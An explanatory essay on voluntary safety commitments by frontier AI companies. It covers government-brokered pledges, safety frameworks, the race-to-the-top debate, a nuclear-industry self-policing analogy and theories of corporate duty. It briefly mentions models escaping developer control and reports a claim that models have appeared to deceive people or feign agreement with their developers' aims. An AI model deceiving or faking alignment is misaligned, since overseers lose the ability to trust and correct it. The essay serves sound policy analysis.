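# Voluntary Limits and Commitments by AI Companies: Do They Serve the Public Good?

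## What AI companies promise, and how to judge a promise

A voluntary commitment is a limit or duty that a company takes on when no law requires it. Since 2023, AI companies have made many such commitments, most of them about general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The most important come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of the day, or models close to them. These commitments mostly address the risk that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carry out serious cyberattacks, or escape its developer's control.

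The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that most efforts to manage these risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements. Much therefore depends on what the companies promise and whether they keep their promises.

### Four kinds of self-restraint

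The simplest kind of promise is the product refusal, a company's decision not to build, sell or allow a certain product, type of content or use. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT had no "sexbot avatar".

An if-then commitment is a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will not proceed without safeguard Y". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, requires the company to halt further development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level of dangerous capability until its safeguards meet a matching standard. Companies collect such promises in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that names dangerous capability levels and the safeguards each one triggers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, compares twelve of these frameworks. The promised responses vary. In the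 versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta would stop developing a model at its highest risk level. Nvidia, at its own highest level, would write a detailed risk assessment and seek approval from an independent committee, such as its AI ethics committee, but does not promise to stop.

Companies also make pledges to governments. In July 2023, for example, Amazon, Google and five other companies told the White House that they would use independent experts to help test their major new models. Finally, some companies adopt a corporate structure meant to protect their mission. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns.

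These kinds of promise overlap. In Seoul in 2024, for example, sixteen companies promised governments that they would write if-then commitments. Some kinds are harder to undo than others. An executive can withdraw a product refusal in an afternoon, while changing a company's legal form usually takes at least a formal vote.

### Pledges that governments have brokered

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight of them, which in brief are:

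1. test models inside and outside the company, through attempts to make them misbehave ("red-teaming"), for biological, chemical, cyber and other risks;
2. share information about dangers and safeguards with other companies and governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways for people to tell when audio or images come from AI;
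6. publish reports on what each significant new model can do, where it fails and how people should and should not use it;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

The last item goes beyond avoiding harm, but it is also among the vaguest, because the companies agreed to "support" such work without naming a sum, a project or a date.

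Two clauses limited the commitments. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful overall than anything then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, this let a company release a new model no better than GPT-4 without testing it under the pledge. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* noted that the text contained no enforcement terms, but that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration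 Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023): Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability.

The 2023 signatories had agreed to test and report, but the text did not bind them to hold back a model that did badly. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to hold back models in extreme cases. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists most of the large American developers alongside Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework was to set thresholds at which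 severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", explain how the company had chosen them, and describe what it would do if it reached one. "In the extreme", the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below the thresholds.

Each company, however, sets its own threshold for intolerable risk. Home governments were to have a say only "as appropriate", so a developer that set a high threshold could keep its word and stop very little. The signatories also stated that their approaches "may evolve", provided they publish the changes and the reasons. They could withhold information from the public if disclosing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that further organisations had joined by February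 2025.

Companies in China have also made safety commitments. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed commitments under a state-backed industry alliance, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). They agreed to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. An updated version in July 2025 added five more companies and language on the abuse of AI in "frontier fields".

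The most recent US pledge is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have since agreed to a first set of deadlines at the end of December (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

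### Two meanings of "public good"

AI companies often say their purpose is to benefit everyone. Google DeepMind, for example, states that it is working "to ensure AI benefits everyone", a goal that *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) contrasts with the companies' incentive to beat their competitors. The public good in this sense is whatever benefits people in general.

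Economists use "public good" more narrowly, to mean something that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person's use does not diminish, such as clean air. The economist Paul Samuelson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, wrote that each person's consumption of such a good "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption". A company that sells an AI tool for finding cancer drugs may do a great deal for the common benefit, but the tool is not a public good in the economist's sense because the company can shut out anyone who does not pay.

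The economic sense of "public good" explains why companies may spend too little on safety even when they all want it. Private firms undersupply public goods because they cannot collect payment from everyone who benefits. Open Oregon's textbook chapter *Public Goods* uses national defence as its example, and some safety work looks similar. Suppose that ten developers could each spend $10 million on a safeguard, and that every safeguard spares each of the ten $3 million in expected losses from accidents that would discredit the whole industry. If all ten pay, each spends $10 million and saves $30 million. Yet whatever the other nine do, each developer is $7 million better off not paying, because its own safeguard saves it only $3 million. These figures are invented, and they leave out the additional gains to the public, which appear in no company's accounts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes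 the same free-rider problem among real developers, in which each benefits when others invest in safety and prefers that others bear the cost.

Some safety work does not fit this picture, because customers will pay for a model that does not leak their data, and a developer can keep a safety technique secret. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, mathematically models a market in which one company supplies a language model and several competing firms build products on it. In this analysis, competition generally pushes the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, but the supplier can invest too little because it is not fully compensated for the value its safety work creates. The result is theoretical and does not measure what companies spend, but frontier developers are in the supplier's position.

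Research is probably the clearest case. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that the market may undersupply exploratory safety research because the results spill over to other firms and the costs are fixed and upfront. The same features can make cooperation easier. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that some safety advances offer little competitive edge, so rivals lose little by sharing them, much as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety.

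### Five tests of a promise

If one company bears the burden of safety while everyone benefits, it has a reason to announce restraint without practising it. Five questions help in judging a promise: is it specific, does the company give anything up by keeping it, is it hard to reverse, can outsiders check it, and does it still work if rivals do not follow?

If a promise is specific, readers can check later whether the company kept it. The 2023 pledges vary in how specific they are, even within one document. The companies agreed that marks on AI-generated audio and images should identify the service or model that made the content, and they exempted the default voices of AI assistants. On societal risks, they agreed only to "prioritize research". The frontier safety frameworks have a similar weakness. Bengio and colleagues found that they typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds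 common in aviation and nuclear power.

A promise is better evidence of a company's intent when it requires a sacrifice that a company without that intent would not make. Economists call this a costly signal. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that the companies making the 2023 pledges would already be testing their models before release, and that the commitment did not detail what the testing would involve or who would do it. A promise to continue an existing practice could be ethics washing, the use of ethical pledges mainly to look responsible or to ward off regulation. Such a promise still has some value, because a company will find it more awkward to drop a practice it has announced. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, told the UK government that he expected the Seoul pledges to help the public judge whether individual companies were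 doing enough.

Companies have a fair argument for keeping some freedom to change their promises. The science of testing AI is young, and a threshold that seems sensible this year may turn out to measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed the Seoul text partly because it allowed companies to refine their approaches as the science developed. A promise can allow for that and still be hard to reverse, if loosening it takes time, a public explanation or someone else's consent. The danger is that a company could otherwise relax a limit on its own just as the limit starts to constrain it.

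Most promises have been weakest on whether outsiders can check them. Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of whether developers comply with their own frameworks, which they attributed to the newness of the frameworks, scarce public information and a lack of standard audits. The 2026 accord brings in an external auditor but, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, sets no common testing method.

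Competitors can undermine a voluntary limit in two ways. A company may abandon its limit because competitors without one are overtaking it. OpenAI expresses concern in its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, about development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Or a company may keep its limit while another company's model causes the harm the limit was meant to prevent. Some promises avoid both problems. For example, a developer that guards its model weights against theft reduces the danger from its own model whatever its competitors do, and also protects its own property.

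### The tests on an invented pledge

Suppose that a developer called Tarn publishes this sentence: "Our models will never pose an unacceptable risk of helping anyone build a biological weapon."

Tarn's pledge names one danger, which is more than many pledges do, but it gives no measure of "unacceptable." Tarn alone decides what the word means, so it can keep the pledge without ever losing a sale. It can also edit the web page overnight, even though the pledge says "never." Tarn runs the tests and publishes no results, so outsiders might learn of a breach only after a disaster. A person whom Tarn's model turns away can try a rival's, though having one fewer source is still some gain.

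Now suppose Tarn rewrites its promise. Before any release, an outside laboratory will measure how well untrained volunteers plan a fixed set of laboratory tasks with the model's help. If they complete over 20% more tasks than volunteers with only a search engine, Tarn will not release the model until added safeguards bring the figure below 20%. The laboratory will publish every result within 30 days, and Tarn will give a year's public notice before loosening any of these terms.

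The new version specifies a number, a procedure and when it applies, but it covers only release, so Tarn could still use a dangerous model internally. Keeping it could cost Tarn months of sales. A year's notice would probably cover at least the next model, but Tarn could drop the notice clause itself unless a contract or law prevents it. Outsiders can read the results, but Tarn chose the laboratory and pays it.

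The better pledge is more vulnerable to competition. Keeping it now requires a sacrifice, so Tarn has more reason to drop it when a competitor releases a similar model without testing. Tarn could add a clause that lifts the limit whenever this happens, but then its least careful competitor would in effect decide when the limit applied.

### What people disagree about

People who agree on how a pledge scores can still disagree about how much a company owes the public and what will make it deliver. Under the harm-avoidance standard, a company meets its duty to the public by not causing harm and has no further duty to do good. The opposing view is that frontier developers also have a duty to direct some of what they build towards needs that the market neglects.

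There are two positions on what makes companies keep their promises. One is that restraint by leading companies raises standards across the industry, because customers, rivals and lawmakers come to expect the same of everyone. The other is that only law makes a limit binding. Paul Scharre, of the think tank CNAS, took a similar view of the 2023 pledges, writing in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that this first step "must lead towards future binding regulations".

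## The view that restraint by leading companies raises the whole industry

People who hold this view think a company can change what its competitors do by adopting a limit first and showing that it is commercially viable, though they accept that no company can make AI safe by restraining only itself. The best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to Fortune (2025), he wants a "race to the top", in which companies compete to build safer systems, instead of a "race to the bottom", in which they release products as fast as they can regardless of the risks.

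### How a race to the top works

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that the danger from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. When several companies can build powerful models, one company's caution reduces the danger only a little unless the others adopt its methods. Amodei thinks they will, partly because they can use any safety technique that a rival publishes, and partly because responsible practices attract talented staff.

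Amodei describes the effect on hiring. Anthropic adopts some responsible practice, X, and some candidates choose Anthropic over other employers because of it. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in X once a few candidates have done so. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar influence, and he compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to direct it.

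If he is right, the race to the top partly solves the free-rider problem. In the invented example of ten developers, each was $7 million better off not paying for a safeguard. If the safeguard also helped a developer win staff and customers worth more than that, going first would be profitable. Once all ten had the safeguard, it would no longer give anyone an edge, but a developer that dropped it would lose staff and customers to the other nine. This works only for practices that outsiders can see and care about. For example, a job candidate can read a published safety policy but cannot easily tell whether a company rushed its tests.

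The evidence about hiring is Amodei's own account, and he names neither the practices nor the companies that copied them. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in a reply on his Substack, points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to cite one of these practices whether or not it was the deciding factor, so other companies may overestimate how much it helps with recruiting. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

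Amodei also describes restraint that cost Anthropic commercially. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, recorded in 2025, he said that the company funded research on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings to understand its behavior, for about four years before the work had any commercial value. Anthropic published all of it. He also said that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. Amodei believes that the delay had real commercial consequences, which makes it stronger evidence of Anthropic's commitment. It is a less persuasive example of leadership, because OpenAI released ChatGPT and the race began anyway. Rivals can adopt published research more easily than they can copy a delay,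 since they give up nothing by using the research.

### How frontier safety frameworks spread

Frontier safety frameworks are the strongest evidence for this view. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into "AI safety levels", based on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens, and required stricter safeguards at each level. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to write their own frameworks. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies all followed "within a few months". OpenAI did, but Google DeepMind took eight months. He added that Anthropic sometimes follows the others.

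Rivals copied the idea of a framework without its most demanding promise, so the frameworks were more alike in structure than in strictness. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, compared the first three for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. OpenAI limited release to models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and further development to those at "high" or lower. Anthropic promised to pause release and development where necessary to get its safeguards ready. Google DeepMind listed possible safeguards but decided case by case which ones a dangerous model required. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company could stop or adopt "additional protocols" such as more precise tests.

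Companies that adopted policies like Anthropic's may not have been copying it. Dubach suggests in *Two Anthropics* that large laboratories facing similar regulatory pressure may have developed similar policies in parallel, and warns that the race-to-the-top claim is therefore hard to disprove. Karnofsky's account gives this some support. In 2023 he worked with METR to define such policies and make a public case for them, and he privately encouraged companies to adopt them. The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, was raising similar ideas before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, so companies were hearing similar suggestions from several sources. Anthropic's example probably helped, though nobody can say how much, because it is easier to ask a company for something its competitor has already published.

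The order of events is clearer in a more recent case. In the autumn of 2026 Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors with access close to that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, OpenAI then made the same commitment, and the White House accord of 29 September recommended similar steps. Mowshowitz praises both companies for the promise but reports that neither is giving evaluators the full access it described, partly to protect intellectual property.

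### The price of staying in front

Amodei concedes that his strategy has a drawback. A race to the top works better for the leading company, which has more influence over others. But to have the influence it wants, Anthropic has to keep building more capable models, which push competitors to build faster. Amodei answers that many others can build powerful AI too, so how they build it matters enormously. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He also says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does this, but not always.

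In a footnote, Amodei adds that a company that is not in the lead can still start a race to the top, though with less force. Mowshowitz thinks this weakens the case for being at the front. His larger complaint is that Anthropic's "top" is "woefully inadequate". He sees Anthropic in two races, one towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and one towards better safety practices. If the best current practices would not make superintelligence safe, then persuading every company to adopt them does little to make up for having hurried everyone towards it.

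The disagreement is about whether careful engineering is enough. Amodei believes that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. If so, spreading good habits justifies some acceleration. But if nobody yet knows how to control systems much more capable than people, the same habits could leave all the companies equally unprepared. Amodei says he would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover this in time. This objection seems strong, since a company's leaders are badly placed to judge when their business should halt.

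Another difficulty is that rivals can match only what the leader keeps doing, and Anthropic loosened its scaling policy in 2026. Dubach argues that rivals become less willing to copy Anthropic as it becomes a more serious competitor for revenue and contracts. The hiring example suggests the opposite, because a company has more reason to study a competitor that is taking its recruits. Neither writer offers data that would settle the question.

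### Karnofsky's case for promising early

Even a low standard could be useful if lawmakers later built on it. This is a large part of Karnofsky's argument for making if-then commitments before any model triggers them. In his main example, the trigger is a model whose advice would give someone with a college education but no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. A developer with such a model would have to ensure that determined users could not get this help and that terrorists were highly unlikely to steal the model's weights. A developer that could not do both should not release or even store the model.

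For a company whose models are far below the trigger, the promise requires little more than running the tests. People who expect the danger soon and people who think it will never come can therefore both support it, since they disagree only about when, or whether, the expensive safeguards will be required. The promise also gives engineers a deadline. A company that expects to reach the trigger in two years knows what security it must have by then, and Anthropic said that it had greatly increased hiring in several teams to have its safeguards ready in time. Karnofsky thinks this could produce a race to the top, because if developers may release powerful models only with strong safeguards, the one with the best safeguards can sell first.

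Companies are also well placed to begin because they have the expertise and can move quickly. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied self-policing in several dangerous industries after the 2010 disaster, observed that few people have the skills these fields need and that governments often cannot match private salaries. StoneTurn, a consultancy that reviewed safety in the US nuclear industry, noted that workplace safety rules take so long to write that best practice may be far ahead of them by the time they take effect. Karnofsky similarly argues that because tests for dangerous AI capabilities are very new, trial and error inside companies may be the quickest way to learn which ones work. However, even if developers are the first to see a danger, they may see it only after releasing the model. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that nobody truly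 knows what a model can do "until they're deployed to a million people".

Karnofsky expects voluntary promises to fail in the long run when they conflict with large commercial opportunities, and he wants governments to regulate developers more strictly than they would regulate themselves. In September 2024 he imagined voluntary commitments coming first, then industry standards and outside audits, and then, perhaps in as little as two years, regulation based on what had worked. Two years later a few jurisdictions had turned some of these practices into law, but the main US agreement, the White House accord, was another voluntary one. He would also let early promises include an escape clause, under which a company could drop its limits if a rival without any was close to building a more capable model. Such a clause keeps careful companies from falling behind, but it frees them from the limits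 when competition is fiercest. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and through her has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubts that triggers work as planned. It lists conditions for pausing that a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as a model that appears to deceive people or to feign agreement with its developers' aims. The post argues that models have since met or nearly met all of these conditions, so companies should pause now. No company had signed the list, so none broke a promise, but the example shows how a threshold that sounds alarming in advance can seem ordinary by the time a model crosses it. That is a reason to write the threshold down and let someone other than the developer apply it.

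### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear companies built a system of this kind among themselves. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the accident harmed every company in the industry. Public support for nuclear energy fell from 69% in 1977 to 46%, and companies cancelled nearly 100 planned or partly built reactors. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence in addition to obeying stricter federal rules, and before the end of the year the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

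Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* is the best-known account of what followed. The title refers to the executives' belief that a disaster at any one plant would endanger all of them, so each had a stake in how well the others ran their reactors. Michael Morris, chairman of the utility American Electric Power, said "we sink or swim together" in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

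INPO inspects each site about every two years. As the oil spill commission described it in 2011, the process takes five or six weeks, and a team of about 20 people spends two of them at the plant. About a third of the team are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies for that one inspection. The team examines operations, maintenance and engineering, and watches staff handle simulated emergencies. Inspectors who work at other plants know where problems tend to go unnoticed, and they take good ideas back to their own plants.

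In 2010 testimony reprinted by StoneTurn, James Ellis, then INPO's president, said that after the first few rounds of inspections some members were still not responding to the findings. A group of senior executives recommended blunter reports and a numerical rating for each plant. INPO now grades every site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president meets privately with the chief executives and reveals all the grades. In 2011 about 40% of sites had a 1, another 40 to 50% had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s.

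INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but according to Ellis, it pressed several operators to shut down or delay a restart until they had fixed specific problems. Rees describes in detail how it got the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania replaced. The industry's collective insurer covers only INPO members and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating costs a company money as well as embarrassing it.

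Ellis reported large improvements. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have generated at full power and had seven automatic shutdowns a year. By 2010 it produced over 91% and had none, and its workers received about a sixth as much radiation. INPO was not the only cause, because the accident also led to more federal regulation and tougher enforcement, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* recounts. The system also missed problems that led to a near disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in the early 2000s, which StoneTurn describes. Later reviews concluded that the plant and its federal regulator could have prevented it by following established procedures.

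That regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was important to INPO's success. INPO tells the NRC when it discovers serious problems at a plant, and every executive at the private meeting knows that the company needs federal permission to operate. According to Rees, the industry founded INPO partly to escape stricter regulation. Self-policing has gone badly where no such authority backed it. The oil spill commission cites a voluntary programme, begun in 2004, in which the largest US investment banks assessed their own risks. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission ended it in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". The commission also cites the US environmental agency's decision to leave toxic coal ash to a voluntary industry plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

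INPO nevertheless reviewed plants more closely than the regulator did. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, said its reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", according to Camacho (2026) in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. Inspectors who are colleagues can ask about habits and management, which a federal inspector checking compliance with rules may never examine.

### Copying the institute for AI

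In October 2026 Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, proposed a similar arrangement for AI in the Live Science article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. Developers would evaluate one another's most advanced models before release, share safety information securely, agree on capabilities that none of them would build, and let independent auditors check that they complied. The state would act as "a background enforcer". Bhardwaj argues that a disaster at one AI company could discredit them all. He accepts that the companies might use such a body to shut out competitors or delay regulation, and that model weights are easier to hide than nuclear plants.

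The comparison is weaker in other respects too. Most American utilities of the 1980s sold electricity in their own territories, so an engineer could help another company's plant without taking customers from his own employer. AI developers sell to the same customers, and an inspector from a rival would see highly valuable secrets. Cooperation could also conflict with competition law. Scientific American's *Safety First* reported that the oil industry might need an exemption from antitrust law to copy INPO.

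AI companies also lack a regulator that can withdraw their permission to operate and an insurer that charges careless members more. The White House accord provides for outside audits, and in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path towards a standard of self-regulation. But without a common testing method, auditors cannot give the six chief executives who signed the accord grades to compare in private.

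It would be harder to decide whether an AI institute should keep its assessments secret. INPO shows a plant's full report only to the company that owns it, so that staff will speak frankly, and it fought the consumer advocate Ralph Nader in court for nine years, until 1993, to keep its assessments private. StoneTurn thinks INPO would be more powerful if it published the best and worst results. The choice matters more for AI, because Amodei's race to the top depends on companies competing for staff and customers, who cannot choose a company for its safety grade if they never see it. An AI institute that worked as INPO does would do little for that competition and would have to rely on embarrassment among executives.

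Peer pressure also works only on companies that join. Ellis said in 2010 that every company operating a US nuclear plant had belonged to INPO since it was founded. By 2026, however, several new reactor companies were reluctant to join. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Frontier AI already has this problem, since the accord's six signatories are all American and Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed.

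## The view that avoiding harm is all a company owes

Competition and peer pressure may spread good practice through an industry, but they do not determine how much a company owes the public. If a company need only avoid harm, an AI developer must keep its models from helping terrorists, for example, but has no duty to build a tool for a rare disease if nobody will pay for it. The main sources for this view predate today's AI, and they differ on how much a company must do to avoid harm.

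### Friedman and the rules of the game

In *A Friedman doctrine*, an essay for the New York Times, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) described a corporate executive as an employee of the company's owners, whose job is to do what they want, which will usually be to make as much money as possible. He added that the executive must obey both the law and "ethical custom". The essay ends by quoting one of his own books, in which he wrote that a business must stay within "the rules of the game" and compete openly, "without deception or fraud".

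Friedman thought an executive who takes on a "social responsibility", such as cutting pollution by more than the law requires or the company's interests justify, is spending other people's money. Shareholders pay through lower returns, customers through higher prices, or employees through lower wages. Friedman considered this a tax, and he objected that the public had no say in who imposed it or how they spent the money. He answered people who say urgent problems cannot wait for slow governments by arguing that they had failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and wanted to get their way undemocratically.

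This leaves room for considerable restraint. Friedman accepted spending that serves a company's long-run interest, as when a large employer improves its town to attract better staff, and objected only to executives calling it social responsibility. Amodei's race to the top would be acceptable on the same grounds wherever careful practices do win recruits and customers. Owners may also choose a purpose other than profit, as the founders of a hospital do, so Friedman's complaint has less force against a company whose investors knew from the start that it might put safety first. A developer that advertises a safeguard it does not use is deceiving its customers, which Friedman's rules forbid.

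"Ethical custom" is the least clear of Friedman's limits. He did not say which customs count, and an industry as young as frontier AI has few. An executive who discovers a danger that no law or custom yet covers would get little guidance from the essay.

### The moral minimum

Two years later John Simon, Charles Powers and Jon Gunnemann published *The Ethical Investor*, a study for Yale of what a university should do about the companies whose shares it owns. As Peat (1973) explains in *The University Portfolio and Social Responsibility*, they concluded that a company must avoid and correct "social injury", but only injury it causes itself. They called this the "moral minimum". They thought individuals might also have duties to do good, but companies did not.

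Mundheim, in *The University as a Shareholder and Investor in Publicly Held Corporations*, quotes their definition of social injury as the harmful effect of a company's activities on consumers, employees or other people. The definition includes in particular activities that break laws protecting health, safety or basic freedoms, or that frustrate the enforcement of those laws. Mundheim illustrates the limit of a company's duty with the example of a company that expands a factory. The company may have to reduce the disruption this causes, but it need not improve conditions that would have been just as bad without the expansion.

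In their first hypothetical case, the authors expect much more of a company than Friedman does. The company discharges industrial waste into waterways and appears to comply with the relevant laws, but the laws are inadequate and the authors still consider the discharge a social injury. They accept that a company paying for a thorough clean-up alone would be at a disadvantage against its competitors, so they would have shareholders urge it to lead an industry-wide effort. Peat infers that a company is at fault if it does not even encourage such an effort. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not excuse a dangerous practice just by pointing out that its rivals do the same, and would have to press for a common rule.

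The book holds shareholders to a more demanding principle, named after Kew Gardens, the part of New York where Kitty Genovese was murdered in 1964. Peat summarises it as a duty to do whatever one can to prevent an injury, even one that somebody else caused, if nobody else is going to act. He considers this one of the book's major weaknesses, because the principle rests on a metaphor rather than an argument. The principle also makes the moral minimum harder to defend. If a university, as a shareholder, must sometimes prevent harm it did not cause, the book needs to explain why a company with far more power to help never must.

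### Respecting rights without fulfilling them

The United Nations applied similar thinking to human rights in its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011 (UNDP, 2011). Fredman (2006) explains that human rights give states duties to respect rights by not interfering with people, to protect people from one another, and to fulfil rights by providing for people.

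Under the principles, companies need only respect rights. A company should avoid infringing them and should address any harm to them that it is involved in, even where national law does not require this. It may choose to do more. For example, a developer of software tutors has no duty to give free tutors to children without a school, but it must not sell a school a tutor that teaches girls less well than boys.

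### Four reasons for stopping there

One reason to ask only that companies avoid harm is that this duty is clear. According to Lichtenberg, in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"*, nobody disputes that people have duties not to harm, but philosophers disagree about whether people have duties to help others and how far those duties go. Duties to help are also hard to limit, since a developer that gives 1% of its computing power to medical research could always give 2%. Hsieh (2017), in *The Responsibilities and Role of Business in Relation to Society*, adds that a duty not to harm binds managers simply as people, whatever one thinks companies are for. This helps a company with users in many countries, who may agree about little else.

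Hsieh also answers the philosopher Joseph Heath, who compares markets to competitive sport. Soccer players may make contact on the field that would be wrong in the street, and Heath thinks market competition similarly suspends some everyday duties. Hsieh replies that markets are no more adversarial than other parts of life, so the ordinary duty not to harm still applies. If he is right, competitive pressure does not excuse a company for harming people.

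A second reason, from Friedman, is that companies are poor judges of the common good. An executive who holds down prices to fight inflation may only cause shortages, and nothing in their career has taught them to predict the effect. In a similar example from Mundheim, an industry that pays to stop polluting may lose its customers to a substitute that pollutes in some other way, and its workers may lose their jobs. This argument works better against companies choosing good causes than against companies looking for dangers in their own products. An AI developer may know little about what schools need, but it knows more than almost anyone about how its own model fails.

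The third reason is that nobody elected companies. Friedman makes this objection when he complains about private taxation, and Hsieh argues that some actions require a political legitimacy that states have and companies lack. Friedman worried less about individual proprietors, partly because they seldom have monopoly power. By that reasoning, the objection is strongest against a handful of frontier developers whose choices affect people all over the world. Mundheim leans towards leaving social judgments to politics, but he admits that society has too many problems for government to handle, that regulation is often unimaginative, and that businesses may influence it more than they should. He adds that voters can take a decision back from companies once the problem is serious enough.

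The final argument is that adults should choose for themselves. Sam Altman made it in October 2025, when critics attacked OpenAI's plan to allow erotica for adults. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, reports that he compared the plan to film ratings and called it part of OpenAI's mission to give people "a lot of freedom" in how they use AI. A company that refuses a lawful product because its managers find it distasteful imposes their taste on customers who disagree. Altman said OpenAI would still not allow things that harm others and would treat users in a mental health crisis differently. OpenAI has a financial interest in this argument because it profits from what its users choose, but the argument could still be right.

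These reasons do not all support the same conclusion. If Friedman is right about private taxation, an executive who spends the owners' money on the public without their agreement does something wrong. If the only problem is that duties to help have no clear limit, the same spending is admirable, though the public cannot demand it. The principles reflect the second position, since they allow companies to support human rights in other ways.

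### What the standard demands

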